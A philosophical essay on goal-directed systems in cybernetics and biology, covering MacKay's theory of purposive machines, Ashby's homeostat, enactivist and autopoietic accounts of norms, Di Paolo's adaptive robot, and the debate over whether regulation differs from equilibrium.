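MacKay drew no such comparison himself. He did not mention Ashby or the homeostat in the lecture, even though both men had by then belonged to the Ratio Club for three years. According to *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises*, MacKay and John Bates came up with the idea for the club, and Ashby wrote in his journal, which Husbands and Holland quote, that he had got into its first meeting.

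Both machines depend on a standard of success that they did not learn. For the homeostat, the standard is its critical angle. For the typewriter, it is a person's judgement of which sequences make sense. If a library of English text replaces the person, the standard becomes resemblance to that text, but somebody still has to choose the library and build the device that makes the comparison. MacKay's theory of learning explains how a system gets better at meeting a standard, and it takes the standard as given.

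### Recognition as a matching response

A goal-directed system must also represent its surroundings. In a guided missile, electrical quantities stand for distances and speeds. MacKay thought engineers could extend this method to facts of any kind by giving each fact a code-number of ones and zeros. Each digit would answer a standard yes-or-no question, as in twenty questions. The machine could then make deductions by doing arithmetic with the code-numbers. He considered this ideal for exact information of limited variety, such as the positions in chess.

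In his 1950 paper, MacKay made the more unusual proposal that a machine represents a thing by what it does in response. He used the word *receptum* for whatever the machine receives from outside, and he identified the meaning of a receptum with a set of probabilities, one for each response the machine might make. Some of these responses are internal and change the machine's own representation of "that which is the case" by building a copy of the receptum in the machine's own symbols.

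The copying distinguishes recognition from mere reception. A camera receives the image of a triangle without recognising anything. A machine could respond to an outline by tracing it internally, using only two acts, "go straight" and "turn". The tracing that fits any triangle is straight, turn, straight, turn, straight, turn, whatever the triangle's side lengths, angles or orientation. The machine can therefore use this pattern of acts as its name for triangles.

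MacKay called what stays the same an *invariant* and the response that fits it "equilibrant", meaning that it balances what comes in. On this view, recognition has much the same form as the heater's behaviour. The machine produces responses and keeps the one that matches the incoming pattern. Because the names are patterns of activity, the machine can also look for regularities among them. A machine with names for triangles, squares and pentagons might find that they all repeat the same pair of acts, and so arrive at something like the idea of a polygon. MacKay called such steps "abstractions from abstractive activity" and thought a machine could form new hypotheses this way.

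This theory makes perception part of purposive action, whereas a simpler view would treat it as a picture the system consults before acting. But the misreading heater's problem now arises inside the machine as well, because a tracing can match the incoming pattern perfectly even when that pattern misrepresents the world.

### Levels that choose goals

Unlike the heater, which cannot change its own criterion, people can change their goals, and MacKay explained this by adding levels. *Machines, Brains, and Persons* (MacKay, 1985) gives a late version of a model he had been developing since the 1950s. In its simplest form, the model has two levels. The organising level selects and carries out courses of action using feedback from the senses. The supervisory level above it selects the goals that the organising level pursues and decides which should have priority when they conflict.

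A household heater could have a primitive version of this. A second device could add up the cost of fuel and lower the heater's criterion from 20°C to 17°C when the week's bill passes £30. The heater would still do all the heating, and the second device would change only the target temperature. If the room were then at 18°C, the heater would stay off, even though the thermometer was accurate and the heater was working correctly.

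The £30 limit is now a criterion too, and something must have determined it. When Martyn Cundy read the 1952 lecture, he objected that a machine of this kind can only seek a "pre-chosen goal", or one of several if it has a random element. He added that it would be just as good to record the sense-impressions of somebody's whole life and play them back. MacKay answered the second point well. Human behaviour includes conversation, and a recording would respond to Cundy's question by replaying an answer to a different question. MacKay did not really answer the point about goals, beyond insisting that originative and purposive behaviour in an artefact was possible in principle.

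MacKay's 1985 model suggests a partial answer. He imagined a supervisory level that represents its surroundings, its priorities, itself and "its own evaluative process". Such a system could revise its highest priorities as well as its lowest, so no single criterion need be permanently fixed. But it would have to judge each revision by the standards it had at the time, and it cannot have chosen the standards it started with. Cundy was therefore right that the first goals must be on the builder's list, but too quick to conclude that all later goals must be on it too.

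MacKay found some evidence for separate levels in patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the cerebral cortex. The two halves could pursue independent and even conflicting goals, but experiments had shown no sign that the topmost, self-supervising level had split. This fits the idea that the brain pursues goals at one level and evaluates them at another. The evidence is weak, because the experiments may not have been suited to revealing a split at the top.

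### Signals sent in order to affect someone

In *Formal Analysis of Communicative Processes* (1972), a chapter for students of animal behaviour, MacKay used his account of goals to distinguish goal-directed signals from those that merely affect the receiver, without asking what the sender consciously intends. A signal is goal-directed if the sender produces it under evaluation, meaning that the receiver's response, as the sender registers it, counts as a success or a failure and affects what the sender does next. For example, a dinner guest who blushes and one who coughs to stop a conversation may both embarrass the other guests, but only the one who coughs is trying to affect them. MacKay titled a later commentary *Evaluation as an indicator of intention* (1978).

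Experiments can test this distinction. Suppose a hen finds grain, calls, and goes quiet after her chicks arrive. She may be calling to bring the chicks, or she may call whenever she sees grain and stop because the chicks have eaten it. An experimenter could keep the chicks away while leaving the grain in place. If the hen calls more loudly, moves towards them or tries a different call, her behaviour depends on whether they arrive. The experimenter could also let the chicks come but replace the grain as they eat it. If the hen still goes quiet, she stopped because the chicks arrived.

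Ernst von Glasersfeld described the human version of this in *The Development of Language as Purposive Behavior*. When a bird pronounces a sentence, we say "Amazing!" and do not suppose that it has told us anything. If people responded that way to everything we said, we would worry, as we would if we turned the steering wheel and the car went straight on. This worry shows that we were speaking in order to produce an effect.

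Such experiments can identify the registered effect more exactly than "the chicks come". If the hen stops calling when a loudspeaker beside her plays the sound of chicks, her criterion concerns what she hears, and real chicks matter to her calling only as a source of that sound. She would then be like the heater with the faulty thermometer.

The absence of correction is harder to interpret. A castaway who throws a letter in a bottle into the sea is trying to reach somebody, but will get no signal back and can't adjust the message. MacKay's account can include this case only if the castaway can do the evaluation beforehand, by comparing the likely effects of different letters. That is reasonable for a person, whose other behaviour gives plenty of evidence of such comparisons. But if an animal has one fixed call, an observer who sees no correction cannot tell whether the animal evaluated the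 call in advance or not at all.

In the 1972 chapter MacKay distinguished whether a signal is goal-directed from whether the receiver takes it to be. If a guest with a cold coughs, the speaker may take the cough as a hint to stop. The cough then changes the speaker's behaviour because the speaker attributes a goal to it, although it has none.

MacKay thought dialogue requires still more. In 1985 he explained that each party forms an internal representation of the other's goals and standards of evaluation. A complete description of one speaker must then include that speaker's picture of the other, who has a similar picture of the first. He concluded that the truth of any complete prediction of the conversation would depend on what the two speakers thought of it, even if every process in both brains obeyed deterministic laws.

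### The agent's account and the observer's

MacKay meant his account of the four parts of a goal-directed system to supplement the agent's own explanation, not replace it. A woman who reaches for a glass may explain that she is thirsty, while a physiologist may explain the same movement by receptors, comparisons and signals to the muscles. MacKay called these *complementary* accounts of one situation, one from the standpoint of the actor and the other from that of the observer.

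MacKay illustrated this with an algebra problem written on a page. A chemist could describe everything on the page as ink, since nothing remains if the ink is taken away. A mathematician could describe the same page completely as algebra. It would be a mistake to look for the place where the algebra moves the ink. MacKay thought people make a similar mistake when they treat a decision as a separate event and wonder how it can push the nerve cells. He suggested that what we call a decision may be, for the observer, an abstraction from a whole pattern of earlier and later events in the brain, so the decision need not come before the physical events.

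The explanation "I reached for the glass because I wanted a drink" belongs to the actor's account. It does not compete with the nerve impulses as a cause, and it doesn't require the future drink to cause anything. The criterion and the mismatch belong to the observer's account, which is complete in its own terms without mentioning wants.

In 1985 MacKay called the two accounts the "I-story" and the "brain-story". Brain science assumes that every fact of experience has some corresponding fact about the nervous system. The correspondence need not be one to one, since several patterns of nerve activity might go with the same experience of seeing a sheet of paper. MacKay wrote that experience cannot change without "some corresponding change" at the lower level, "though again not conversely" (quoted by a critic and repeated in Barclay, 1991, *Donald MacKay and Semi-materialism*). The two stories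 therefore use different vocabularies but cannot vary independently.

The danger is that any two conflicting claims could be excused as complementary. At the 1952 lecture, C. D. Curling asked for better grounds for deciding between descriptions, and MacKay agreed that the real problem was to develop rigorous ways of telling complementary statements from contradictory ones. *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* (Norman, 2004) describes a further philosophical exchange in 1956–57, in which a critic named Alexander argued that MacKay's "complements" must also be "alternatives".

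The heater shows why the problem matters. "The heater is keeping the room at 20°C" and "the heater is keeping its reading at 20°C" differ in more than standpoint, since both belong to the observer's account and the first is false when the thermometer is faulty. A difference in standpoint cannot reconcile two physiologists who disagree about which quantity the thirsty woman's brain is controlling, although it can reconcile a physiologist's account with her own.

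It is also an open question which goal-directed systems have an actor's account. In 1952 MacKay argued that an artefact could meet any exactly specified behavioural test of mind, because specifying the test amounts to specifying a mechanism that can meet it. He did not conclude that such an artefact would be conscious. He gave the Scottish verdict "Not proven" on the question of a fully human personality.

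By 1985 MacKay was more critical of machines that only follow rules. He wrote that when an actor named Bill Bloggs plays Macbeth, the personality on show is Macbeth's, but Bloggs is the only person there. A computer program that acts a part by rule gives us no better reason to believe in an extra person. He still thought that an artificial system that settled some of its choices by internal physical experiments, instead of consulting rules, might embody a conscious agent, but he saw no technical reason to assert or deny this.

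Clinical evidence supports MacKay's decision to define goals without consciousness. He reported that damage to quite small structures deep in the brain can make a patient unconscious while the rest of the brain can still organise complex movements in response to the senses. Conversely, a patient can lose large areas of cortex and stay conscious. If a brain can guide movement by its results when nobody is aware of the movement, finding a criterion and a mismatch inside a system does not show that the system has an I-story.

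## The view that living systems set their own standards

Neither MacKay's heater nor Ashby's homeostat is better or worse off for meeting its own standard. If the room stays cold all winter, the people in it suffer but the heater does not, and the homeostat is not harmed while its switches are still stepping through settings.

Some philosophers and biologists accept that an animal may adapt by changing its own connections until its essential variables return to their limits, but they think Ashby's account leaves out why being inside those limits is better *for the animal*. Ultrastability cannot explain this, because an ultrastable machine will settle within whatever limits it has. They think the account also needs a *norm*, a standard by which a state counts as better or worse for the system itself. They propose that living things have norms because of how they are organised. An organism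 exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, so states that interfere with the rebuilding are bad for it.

This view belongs to *enactivism*, a movement that treats the mind as an activity of living bodies in their surroundings. One branch of enactivism starts from the organisation of life. *Living systems*, a critique of that branch, names Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo as the branch's most notable exponents.

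### Systems that produce themselves

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of *autopoiesis*, or self-production, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system continually produces the parts that produce it. In a cell, for example, enzymes make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work. Maturana wrote in 1970 that the product of the parts' functioning "is the very same organization that produces them".

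Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, explain that the theory distinguishes a system's organisation from its structure. The structure is the molecules, which come and go. The organisation is the pattern of relations among the processes that make those molecules, and it must persist. The psychologist Jean Piaget had described a similar pattern as a cycle. Element A, with material from outside, yields B, and B yields C in the same way. The last element yields A again. The cycle is closed because each element comes from another, but every step needs fresh material from outside.

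Such a system is also *precarious*. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive approach*, use this word for processes that would run down without the rest of the network, even if nothing else changed. Suppose a membrane loses 10 per cent of its molecules every hour and the enzymes replace them. Without the enzymes, only about 35 per cent of the membrane would be left after ten hours, and it would probably have burst long before then. The homeostat's parts do not depend on one another in this way, since its magnets, coils and relays stay intact when the machine is switched off.

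The argument from precariousness to norms starts from the fact that a cell's parts decay, and the cell can replace them only while its temperature, acidity and food supply stay within certain ranges. Outside those ranges the cell ceases to exist, whereas the homeostat changes but still exists after a switch moves. The cell's own organisation therefore determines the boundary between the states it can survive and those it can't, and a biologist discovers this boundary instead of choosing it. The final step is to infer that staying within the boundary is good for the cell and crossing it is bad.

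Even without its last step, the argument provides a reason to exclude the tadpole that becomes a frog when using Ashby's procedure to find the essential variables. The tadpole changes greatly, but it never stops producing its parts.

### Why self-production is not enough

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), Di Paolo accepted most of this but found a gap. Self-production is all-or-nothing, since a system either maintains its organisation or disintegrates, and the theory cannot describe a system that is maintaining itself badly. If norms came from self-production alone, every state short of death would be equally good. But organisms can be alive but ill, tired or starving, and a bacterium that swims towards sugar seems to be improving its position well before its life is in danger.

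Two imaginary cells illustrate the gap. Each starts with 10 units of stored energy and dies if its store reaches zero. A cell gains one unit a minute in sugar and loses one a minute outside it. Both leave the sugar at the same moment. The first drifts and happens to re-enter the sugar after eight minutes. The second turns round whenever its store is at 5 or below and still falling, and it takes a minute to get back.

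| Minutes after leaving the sugar | 0 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the cell that drifts | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Energy of the cell that turns | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Both cells produced themselves for the whole ten minutes, so they do not differ in autopoiesis. But the first survived by luck, and would have died if the sugar had been two minutes further away.

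Di Paolo called the second cell's ability *adaptivity*. A system is adaptive if, at least in some circumstances, it can regulate its own states and its relation to its surroundings when it is close enough to the boundary of survival. To do this, it distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away, and acts differently on the two. This weakens or reverses the dangerous tendencies, so the system does not reach the boundary while still heading outwards.

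Let *d* be the distance from the boundary, which here is the amount of stored energy. Autopoiesis depends only on whether *d* is greater than zero, while adaptivity also depends on whether *d* is rising or falling. The second cell has 5 units at minute 5 and again at minute 7, but it turns only the first time, because by minute 7 its store is growing.

Much of this comes from Ashby. Di Paolo's boundary surrounds a region of states in which the organism can live, like the region in Ashby's definition of adaptation. Di Paolo's condition that the system acts when it is *near* the boundary matches Ashby's requirement that the critical values lie well inside the lethal limits. Di Paolo had asked how, in Ashby's account, an essential variable can leave its limits without causing death. His condition provides an answer, because an organism can be in trouble and respond to it while its organisation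 is still intact.

Di Paolo's definition adds a requirement that the system respond to the direction of change. A homeostat's switch responds to the magnet's position but not its direction of movement. A system that met Di Paolo's definition could have kept the good setting, which the self-adjusting thermostat would have discarded while the water temperature was recovering.

An engineer could give a thermostat this ability by adding a second device that measures how fast the temperature is changing, so adaptivity does not supply a norm by itself either. Di Paolo needs self-production to explain why the boundary matters to the system, and adaptivity to explain how one living state can be better than another.

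### A robot with its eyes swapped

Five years earlier, Di Paolo had tested what Ashby's mechanism could do without self-production. In the 1960s the psychologist J. G. Taylor had studied a person who adapted to spectacles that distorted his vision. Di Paolo built a simulated counterpart, which he described in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000).

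The robot has light sensors on its left and right and a network of simulated neurons that steers it. Its task is to approach a series of lights in turn. Each neuron has a normal range of activity, and its connections change only when its activity is above or below that range. The neurons' activity levels serve as Ashby's essential variables. There is no central test of whether the robot is doing well, so the design resembles Ashby's multistable system, in which every part has its own limits.

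Di Paolo produced the network by artificial evolution, in which a computer scores many candidate networks, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. A network scored well if it kept approaching lights over a long period and its neurons mostly stayed within their ranges. Vision was normal throughout the evolution.

He then swapped the left and right sensors. Like the backwards autopilot, the robots now responded the wrong way, and they could no longer find lights. In most cases the neurons also left their normal ranges, and the connections started to change. After a long period of failure, the robots began to approach lights again. They also eventually recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

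The result is impressive because evolution had never scored a robot on recovering from a swap. It shows that a network can regain a lost skill when its changes respond only to its own internal stability. But the qualifier "in most cases" matters, because steering and internal stability are different things, and a robot can have both, either one alone, or neither.

| | Neurons within their ranges | Some neurons outside their ranges |
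|---|---|---|
| Robot reaches the lights | nothing changes | connections change, and may spoil good steering |
| Robot misses the lights | nothing changes, and the failure continues | connections change, and may restore good steering |

A robot recovers only if missing the lights disturbs its neurons and finding them settles the neurons again. Nothing about light or neurons guarantees either condition. In a later lecture, Di Paolo said explicitly that the link arose because the robots had evolved both to seek light and to be internally stable. A selection procedure that rewarded stability together with fleeing from light might have produced robots that went back to fleeing after a swap. In 2000, Di Paolo had also acknowledged that his promising results left several questions unanswered.

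In a later model, presented in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes*, Santos and colleagues found that an agent that had already adapted did not have to lose its internal stability again each time it switched from one way of behaving to another. Instability may therefore be important for acquiring a new way of behaving without being the usual means of switching between old ones.

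On the enactive view, the robot still has no norms of its own. Its neurons do not decay when they leave their ranges, and it will exist as long as the program runs, whether or not it finds a light.

### What the homeostat lacks

In *Life After Ashby* (2010), Tom Froese and John Stewart argue that this fault goes back to Ashby's whole way of describing systems, which Maturana and Varela inherited. They say that autopoiesis as originally conceived is necessary but not sufficient for life, partly because it does not account for norms. They trace the problem to the abstract general theory of systems in which Maturana and Varela first stated the idea, and take Ashby's cybernetics as the clearest example of such a theory. Ashby had written that the materials of a machine are irrelevant to its study, and Varela and Maturana borrowed the word "irrelevant" from him in 1972.

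Froese and Stewart's remedy was to restrict autopoiesis to chemical systems that produce themselves far from equilibrium, which means they keep going only by taking in energy and matter. The homeostat meets almost none of this standard. It does not make its own magnets, and it does not have to do anything to go on existing, so its essential variables are essential only in name. In a reply to Franchi, *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive* (2013), Froese contrasted Ashby's machines with living beings, which are actively goal-directed. He also accepted Franchi's reading of the homeostat as a model of life as *heteronomous*, or ruled from outside.

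This is a fair criticism of the homeostat, but less clearly a fair criticism of Ashby. He built the machine to find out how a system can become stable, not what makes something alive, and he never suggested that a magnet's angle mattered to it as blood sugar matters to a cat. Vernon argues in *Interpreting Ashby* that Franchi's reading follows from the second edition of *Design for a Brain*, but that the first edition allows an opposite reading that is compatible with autopoiesis.

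Bich and Arnellos object that when Maturana mentioned ultrastability in 1970, he was discussing the nervous system, not the organism as a whole. They think Froese and Stewart relied on a few shared terms and a couple of quotations to argue that Ashby's theory and autopoietic theory rest on the same assumptions. They consider the two "radically incompatible". For Ashby, a machine's organisation is a rule that takes each state to the next, and the possible states are fixed from the start. In autopoietic theory, the organisation is a set of relations among processes that make and destroy components. The homeostat switches among existing settings, whereas a living system keeps remaking its own structure and so changes the range of things it can do.

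Ashby's theory and autopoietic theory may not be strictly incompatible, because both can describe the same cell, but they make different assumptions about it. Ashby could describe a cell that starts to make a new enzyme by including the enzyme's concentration in his list of variables, with an initial value of zero. His rule for how one state leads to the next would then cover the change. But he could write the list only if he already knew which enzymes the cell might make, and the rule would not explain why these variables belong together as one organism. Autopoietic theory is an attempt to explain this.

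### Were the norms already in Ashby?

In *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (September 2026), Šekrst defends Ashby by arguing that fungi have a simple form of cognition although they have no nerves. A fungus grows through soil or wood as a network of fine threads. If it has found food in one direction, it tends to grow back in that direction even after being moved. Šekrst counts this as memory because it helps keep the fungus alive. The bend in a branch is also a trace of the past, but Šekrst doesn't count it as memory because it does nothing to regulate the tree's survival.

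The underlying theory combines Ashby with enactivism. In 2006, the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno argued that early cybernetics reduced purpose to outward behaviour and feedback, and that genuine purpose needs norms internal to the system. Šekrst replies that Ashby had already met this requirement. Essential variables belong to the organism, and when they cross their thresholds, the organism reorganises itself, so it regulates itself by its own standards of viability and does not just react to an external goal.

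This defence largely answers that particular complaint. Barandiaran and Moreno were criticising the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth and colleagues, which placed the goal outside the object. Ashby did not do this, and nobody set the blood sugar level at which a cat's tissues starve.

A standard can be internal in two ways. It may be located inside the system, or it may exist because of the system's own activity. The homeostat's critical angle is internal only in the first way, because the relay is inside the machine but Ashby chose the angle. Šekrst defines norms by what they do, as "viability constraints that trigger system reorganization when violated", and leaves their origin open. If "viability" means only staying within the critical values, the homeostat has norms of its own, which Barandiaran and Moreno would not accept. If it means staying in existence, the homeostat has no such norms, but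 the claim that Ashby's theory was enough also fails, because his definition refers to "given limits" without saying what makes them limits on existence.

Šekrst gives three concepts separate roles, which suggests the second reading. Essential variables specify the constraints an organism must preserve, ultrastability lets it reorganise when regulation fails, and autopoiesis generates the constraints. On this account, Ashby identified the right quantities, and Maturana and Varela explained why a living system has them.

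### Is self-maintenance a norm?

A sceptic can accept every fact in the enactive account and still doubt that it contains any norms. When a cell's membrane tears, its contents leak out, the reactions slow down, and the cell stops replacing its parts. A chemist could predict all of this. Adding that the tear was *bad for* the cell would not improve the prediction or give the chemist anything more to measure. On this view, self-maintenance is as mechanical as the swing of a magnet, and the word "norm" adds an evaluation that the physics does not contain.

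The best answer for defenders of norms is that the evaluation follows from an unusual kind of causal circle. Mossio and Bich argue that biological organisation is teleological because the effects of its activity help to determine the conditions of its own existence. A heart, for example, continues to exist partly because it pumps blood. A stone in a river diverts the water, but it would be there even if it didn't. We can therefore say what a heart is supposed to do by pointing to the effects on which its existence depends, without consulting a designer or an observer's preferences.

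This bears on sense 2 of presupposing a goal, in which someone must name a target region before the definition applies. A self-producing system has a region that nobody had to name, the set of states in which the production of its parts can continue. The circle shows less about sense 3, which concerns whether that region is *good* for the system. A candle flame also maintains itself, since its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and a draught can end the process. Few people would say that the draught wrongs the flame, or even that it is bad for it.

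Mossio and Bich can treat the flame differently because they require a network of constraints that depend on one another, which a flame lacks. A constraint is something, such as a membrane or an enzyme, that channels a process without being used up by it. Cellular automata, grids of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, present a harder case. In the best-known one, the Game of Life, five live cells can form a "glider", which recreates its shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. A collision can destroy it. Gaul (2025) extends the theory of autopoiesis to similar patterns in a wider class of automata, and reconsiders how the theory relates to the enactive approach.

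If some of these patterns produce themselves, either things can go badly for a pattern on a grid or self-production is not enough for norms. Froese and Stewart would exclude the glider because it is not chemical. Bich and Arnellos would accept only domains whose parts transform one another as molecules do. Both restrictions may be biologically sound, but each adds another mechanical fact without answering the sceptic's question of how any collection of such facts amounts to a norm.

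Another question is which system's maintenance sets the standard. A damaged cell in a human body may take itself apart in orderly steps, which protects the rest of the body from cancer. The cell is failing if its norm is to keep itself going, but it is doing what it should if the norm belongs to the whole body. An enactivist can say that both systems have norms and that these conflict, but then needs some further reason to call the cell's behaviour healthy, as most biologists would.

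Other mistakes do not threaten survival. In a well-known experiment, an infant finds a toy several times at place A, watches someone hide it at place B, and reaches for A again. This looks like an error. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama locate the standard in the infant's own goals and habits of action, so the error is that these do not fit together. This account covers much more behaviour than survival does. It also ties the standard less closely to life, because a machine that could not repair any of its parts might still have routines that conflict. Barandiaran and Rama write that purposeful behaviour is the management of such tensions, "not a chain of mechanical causes", but the sceptic can ask what the management consists of, if not mechanical causes.

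Immanuel Kant faced a version of this problem in 1790. He thought that a living thing is both cause and effect of itself, and that we have to judge it as if it were a purpose of nature, but he did not think this judgement gave us knowledge of how nature works. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* presents the organisational approach, to which Mossio and Bich belong, as a way of turning Kant's idea into a claim about nature itself. The approach has made half of the idea scientific, since biologists can investigate whether a system is cause and effect of itself. Whether it has done the same for the other half, about purpose, depends on what "norm" means. If a system's norms are just the conditions under which it goes on existing, then cells certainly have them, and Ashby's experimenter could find them by recording which changes kill the cell. But the chemistry of the membrane does not yet show that cells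 have norms in the sense of a reason to stay alive.

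## Does regulation differ from coming to rest?

One can also ask whether staying within limits takes anything more than coming to rest. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl in any direction always rolls back to the bottom, yet few people would say it has a goal. If adaptation is stability, as Ashby held, the marble seems to be adapted. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls this the "equilibrium problem" and argues that theories of goals based on feedback and stability cannot solve it.

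### One concept for a cube and a thermostat

Ashby knew that his examples differed physically. In section 4/1 of *Design for a Brain* he notes that a cube resting on a table contains a fixed quantity of energy, which restricts how it can move. He says his own subject is systems "abundantly supplied with free energy", such as a thermostat or the governor of a steam engine. The governor's spinning weights move apart as the engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. But his definition of stability covers both kinds of system, because it does not depend on what moves a system along its paths.

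In section 5/8, Ashby supports his view of adaptation with quotations from two physiologists who seem to disagree about whether regulation differs from coming to rest. Pavlov held that a stone and an animal can both exist only while their internal forces balance the external ones. Cannon wrote that when a body made of unstable material stays constant, this is evidence that "agencies are acting or ready to act", but a stone needs no such agencies to stay constant.

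The definition does not distinguish between two baths that behave alike for different reasons. Suppose one bath is in a cool room and has the idealised thermostat with *k* = 1/2, set to 37°C. The other has no heater, but the air around it is always at 37°C, and each minute the water loses half its excess warmth to the air. Water that starts at 40°C passes through 38.5, 37.75 and 37.4°C in both baths. They have the same field, so they are equally stable, and the difference would show only if someone turned off the gas.

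Ashby could reply that stability is adaptation only when the region concerns essential variables. This would exclude a rolling marble, whose position is not an essential variable, but it would not exclude a cooling one. By Ashby's own procedure, a marble's essential variable is temperature, because marbles pushed to different places soon return, whereas marbles heated enough melt and become something very different. Rolling does nothing to control temperature. But a marble heated to 300°C and left alone cools to room temperature, and the hotter it is, the faster it loses heat. A change in an essential variable has set off a process that opposes the change, just as in Ashby's examples from physiology.

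### Ashby's argument that equilibrium is selection

Ten years later, Ashby embraced this breadth in *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), arguing that every isolated determinate system with unchanging laws will develop "organisms" adapted to their environments. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reprints the core of the argument. Systems in general go to equilibrium, and most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system that goes to equilibrium passes from a larger number of states to a smaller one. Ashby called this selection in the purely objective sense that the system rejects some states by leaving them and retains another "by sticking to it". He therefore rejected the common claim that a machine cannot select, replying that every machine does so whenever it goes to equilibrium.

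For example, a system might have ten states, numbered 0 to 9. Once a minute, it halves its number and drops any remainder, so 9 becomes 4, then 2, 1 and 0. If we don't know where it started, all ten states are possible at first. After one minute only five are possible, then three, then two, and after four minutes it must be at 0. Nobody chose 0, and no part of the system compared it with the other numbers.

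The argument explains how order can appear without anyone to impose it, and why whatever lasts tends to resist disturbance. The homeostat keeps a good setting for the same reason. But not every determinate system settles. A counter that adds 1 and goes from 9 back to 0 visits all ten states forever, so all ten remain possible however long we wait. Shalizi called Ashby's claim overstated, having in mind chaotic systems that lose no energy and can wander over almost all their possible states. Shalizi would replace "equilibrium" with "attractor", the modern term for a state or set of states that a system approaches and then keeps to. This covers a thermostat that keeps oscillating around its setting, but not the counter, which never stops visiting any of its states.

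Where systems do settle, Ashby's 1962 selection argument applies to dead ones as well as living ones. When a rat's heart stops, its body cools to room temperature and stays there, so by that argument the carcass has selected that temperature. The living rat stays much warmer than the room. Ashby's 1952 definition can distinguish the two because it specifies a region for the essential variables, which the selection argument does not. Shalizi summarises Ashby's later view as the idea that any determinate system will evolve its own sort of life and intelligence, "possibly in the zero degree". Allowing for a zero degree means that a marble is not a counterexample, but it also leaves the claim unable to explain how a marble differs from a cat. The selection argument explains persistence, but it explains adaptation only when somebody adds a standard for which persisting states count as adaptive.

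### Where the energy comes from

In *Goal-directedness* (Principia Cybernetica Web), Heylighen and Joslyn accept that a goal resembles a stable equilibrium, since many starting states lead to the same final one. But they argue that a stable system returns to equilibrium automatically, "without performing any work or effort", whereas a goal-directed system must intervene to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

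Taken literally, the remark about work is wrong, because gravity does work on the marble as it rolls down. But that energy comes from the disturbance that raised the marble. Raising a five-gram marble by four centimetres takes about 0.002 joules, which the marble gives up on its way back to the bottom. By contrast, if someone cools a ten-litre bath from 37°C to 34°C by replacing some of the water with colder water, the heater must supply about 126,000 joules to warm it again, and none of that energy comes from the disturbance.

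Unlike the marble, the thermostat and the homeostat have an energy supply, and switching it off tests whether their regulation differs from coming to rest. The thermostat's bath cools to room temperature. The homeostat's magnets no longer push one another, so by the equations given earlier they stay wherever somebody leaves them.

Two other cases show that a power supply and an active intervention are separate requirements. Bedau mentions the vortex that forms as a bath drains and lasts only while water keeps flowing. It has a supply of energy and re-forms after someone stirs it, but no part of it intervenes. Some greenhouses have a window-opener containing wax, which expands in the heat and pushes the window open. The opener intervenes, and the greenhouse would overheat without it, but it runs entirely on the heat it helps to remove. If the opener is a regulator, as a gardener would say,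 then regulation requires a part that intervenes but not a separate power supply.

### Nagel's independent variables

Ernest Nagel tried to say what distinguishes such a part. In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in lectures of 1977, he recognised that returning to a state is not enough to make a process goal-directed, because almost every process that reaches equilibrium would then qualify. One of his examples was the water content of mammals' blood, which stays at about 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it. He required the variables that govern such a system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, any value of one can occur with any value of the others.

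A pendulum fails this condition because gravity determines the restoring force at each displacement, so a displacement of 10° cannot occur with the force that belongs to 20°. A steam engine and its governor meet it, because if an engineer disconnects the governor, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the governor's arms.

Bedau tested six readings of the condition and rejected them all. If it requires two independent variables of any kind, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the air temperature changes its length. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet qualifies. If the forces must also be co-ordinated, the condition excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond separately to the blood. If the disturbance must be independent of the response, the condition excludes every working regulator, because a regulator works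 by matching its response to the disturbance. Adding complexity doesn't help either. Bedau imagined a pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge, which is no more goal-directed than any other pendulum.

Nagel's revision required the disturbance and the response to be independent apart from the link that the system itself provides. Bedau replied that a marble in a bowl then meets the requirement too, because smashing the bowl also removes the balance between disturbance and response.

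This reply overlooks a difference between the two cases. After the engineer disconnects the governor, its arms and the engine's speed both still exist, and someone can combine any position of the arms with any speed. Smashing the bowl leaves no restoring force to combine with anything. A tighter version of Nagel's condition would therefore require that one can set the response to any value in its range, whatever the disturbance, by disconnecting a link and without rebuilding the rest. One can unhook a thermostat's lever and hold the gas tap open at 40°C or shut at 34°C, or disconnect a coil of the homeostat and send any current through it. But to change the force on a marble three centimetres from the centre, one would have to reshape the bowl.

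The tightened condition separates the marble from both machines, but it is still too broad. Suppose foxes multiply when rabbits are plentiful and so reduce the number of rabbits. A gamekeeper could put any number of foxes with any number of rabbits, so the condition holds, but few people would conclude that the countryside aims at a steady number of rabbits. The condition identifies feedback through a separate part, which the marble lacks, but such feedback is not enough to show that a system has a goal.

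Nagel doubted that the line was always objective. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, quotes Nagel's reminder that scientists before Newton regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Suppes adds that by 1977 Nagel accepted that independence is relative to the laws of nature known at the time. This relativity matters less for the tightened condition, because anyone can unhook a thermostat's lever, whatever laws physicists discover later.

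Bedau concluded instead that the marble lacks *value*, since its return to the bottom need not benefit anything. He imagined an animal with a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance. The marble rolls as before, but it is now part of a goal-directed system, because the animal benefits from keeping its balance.

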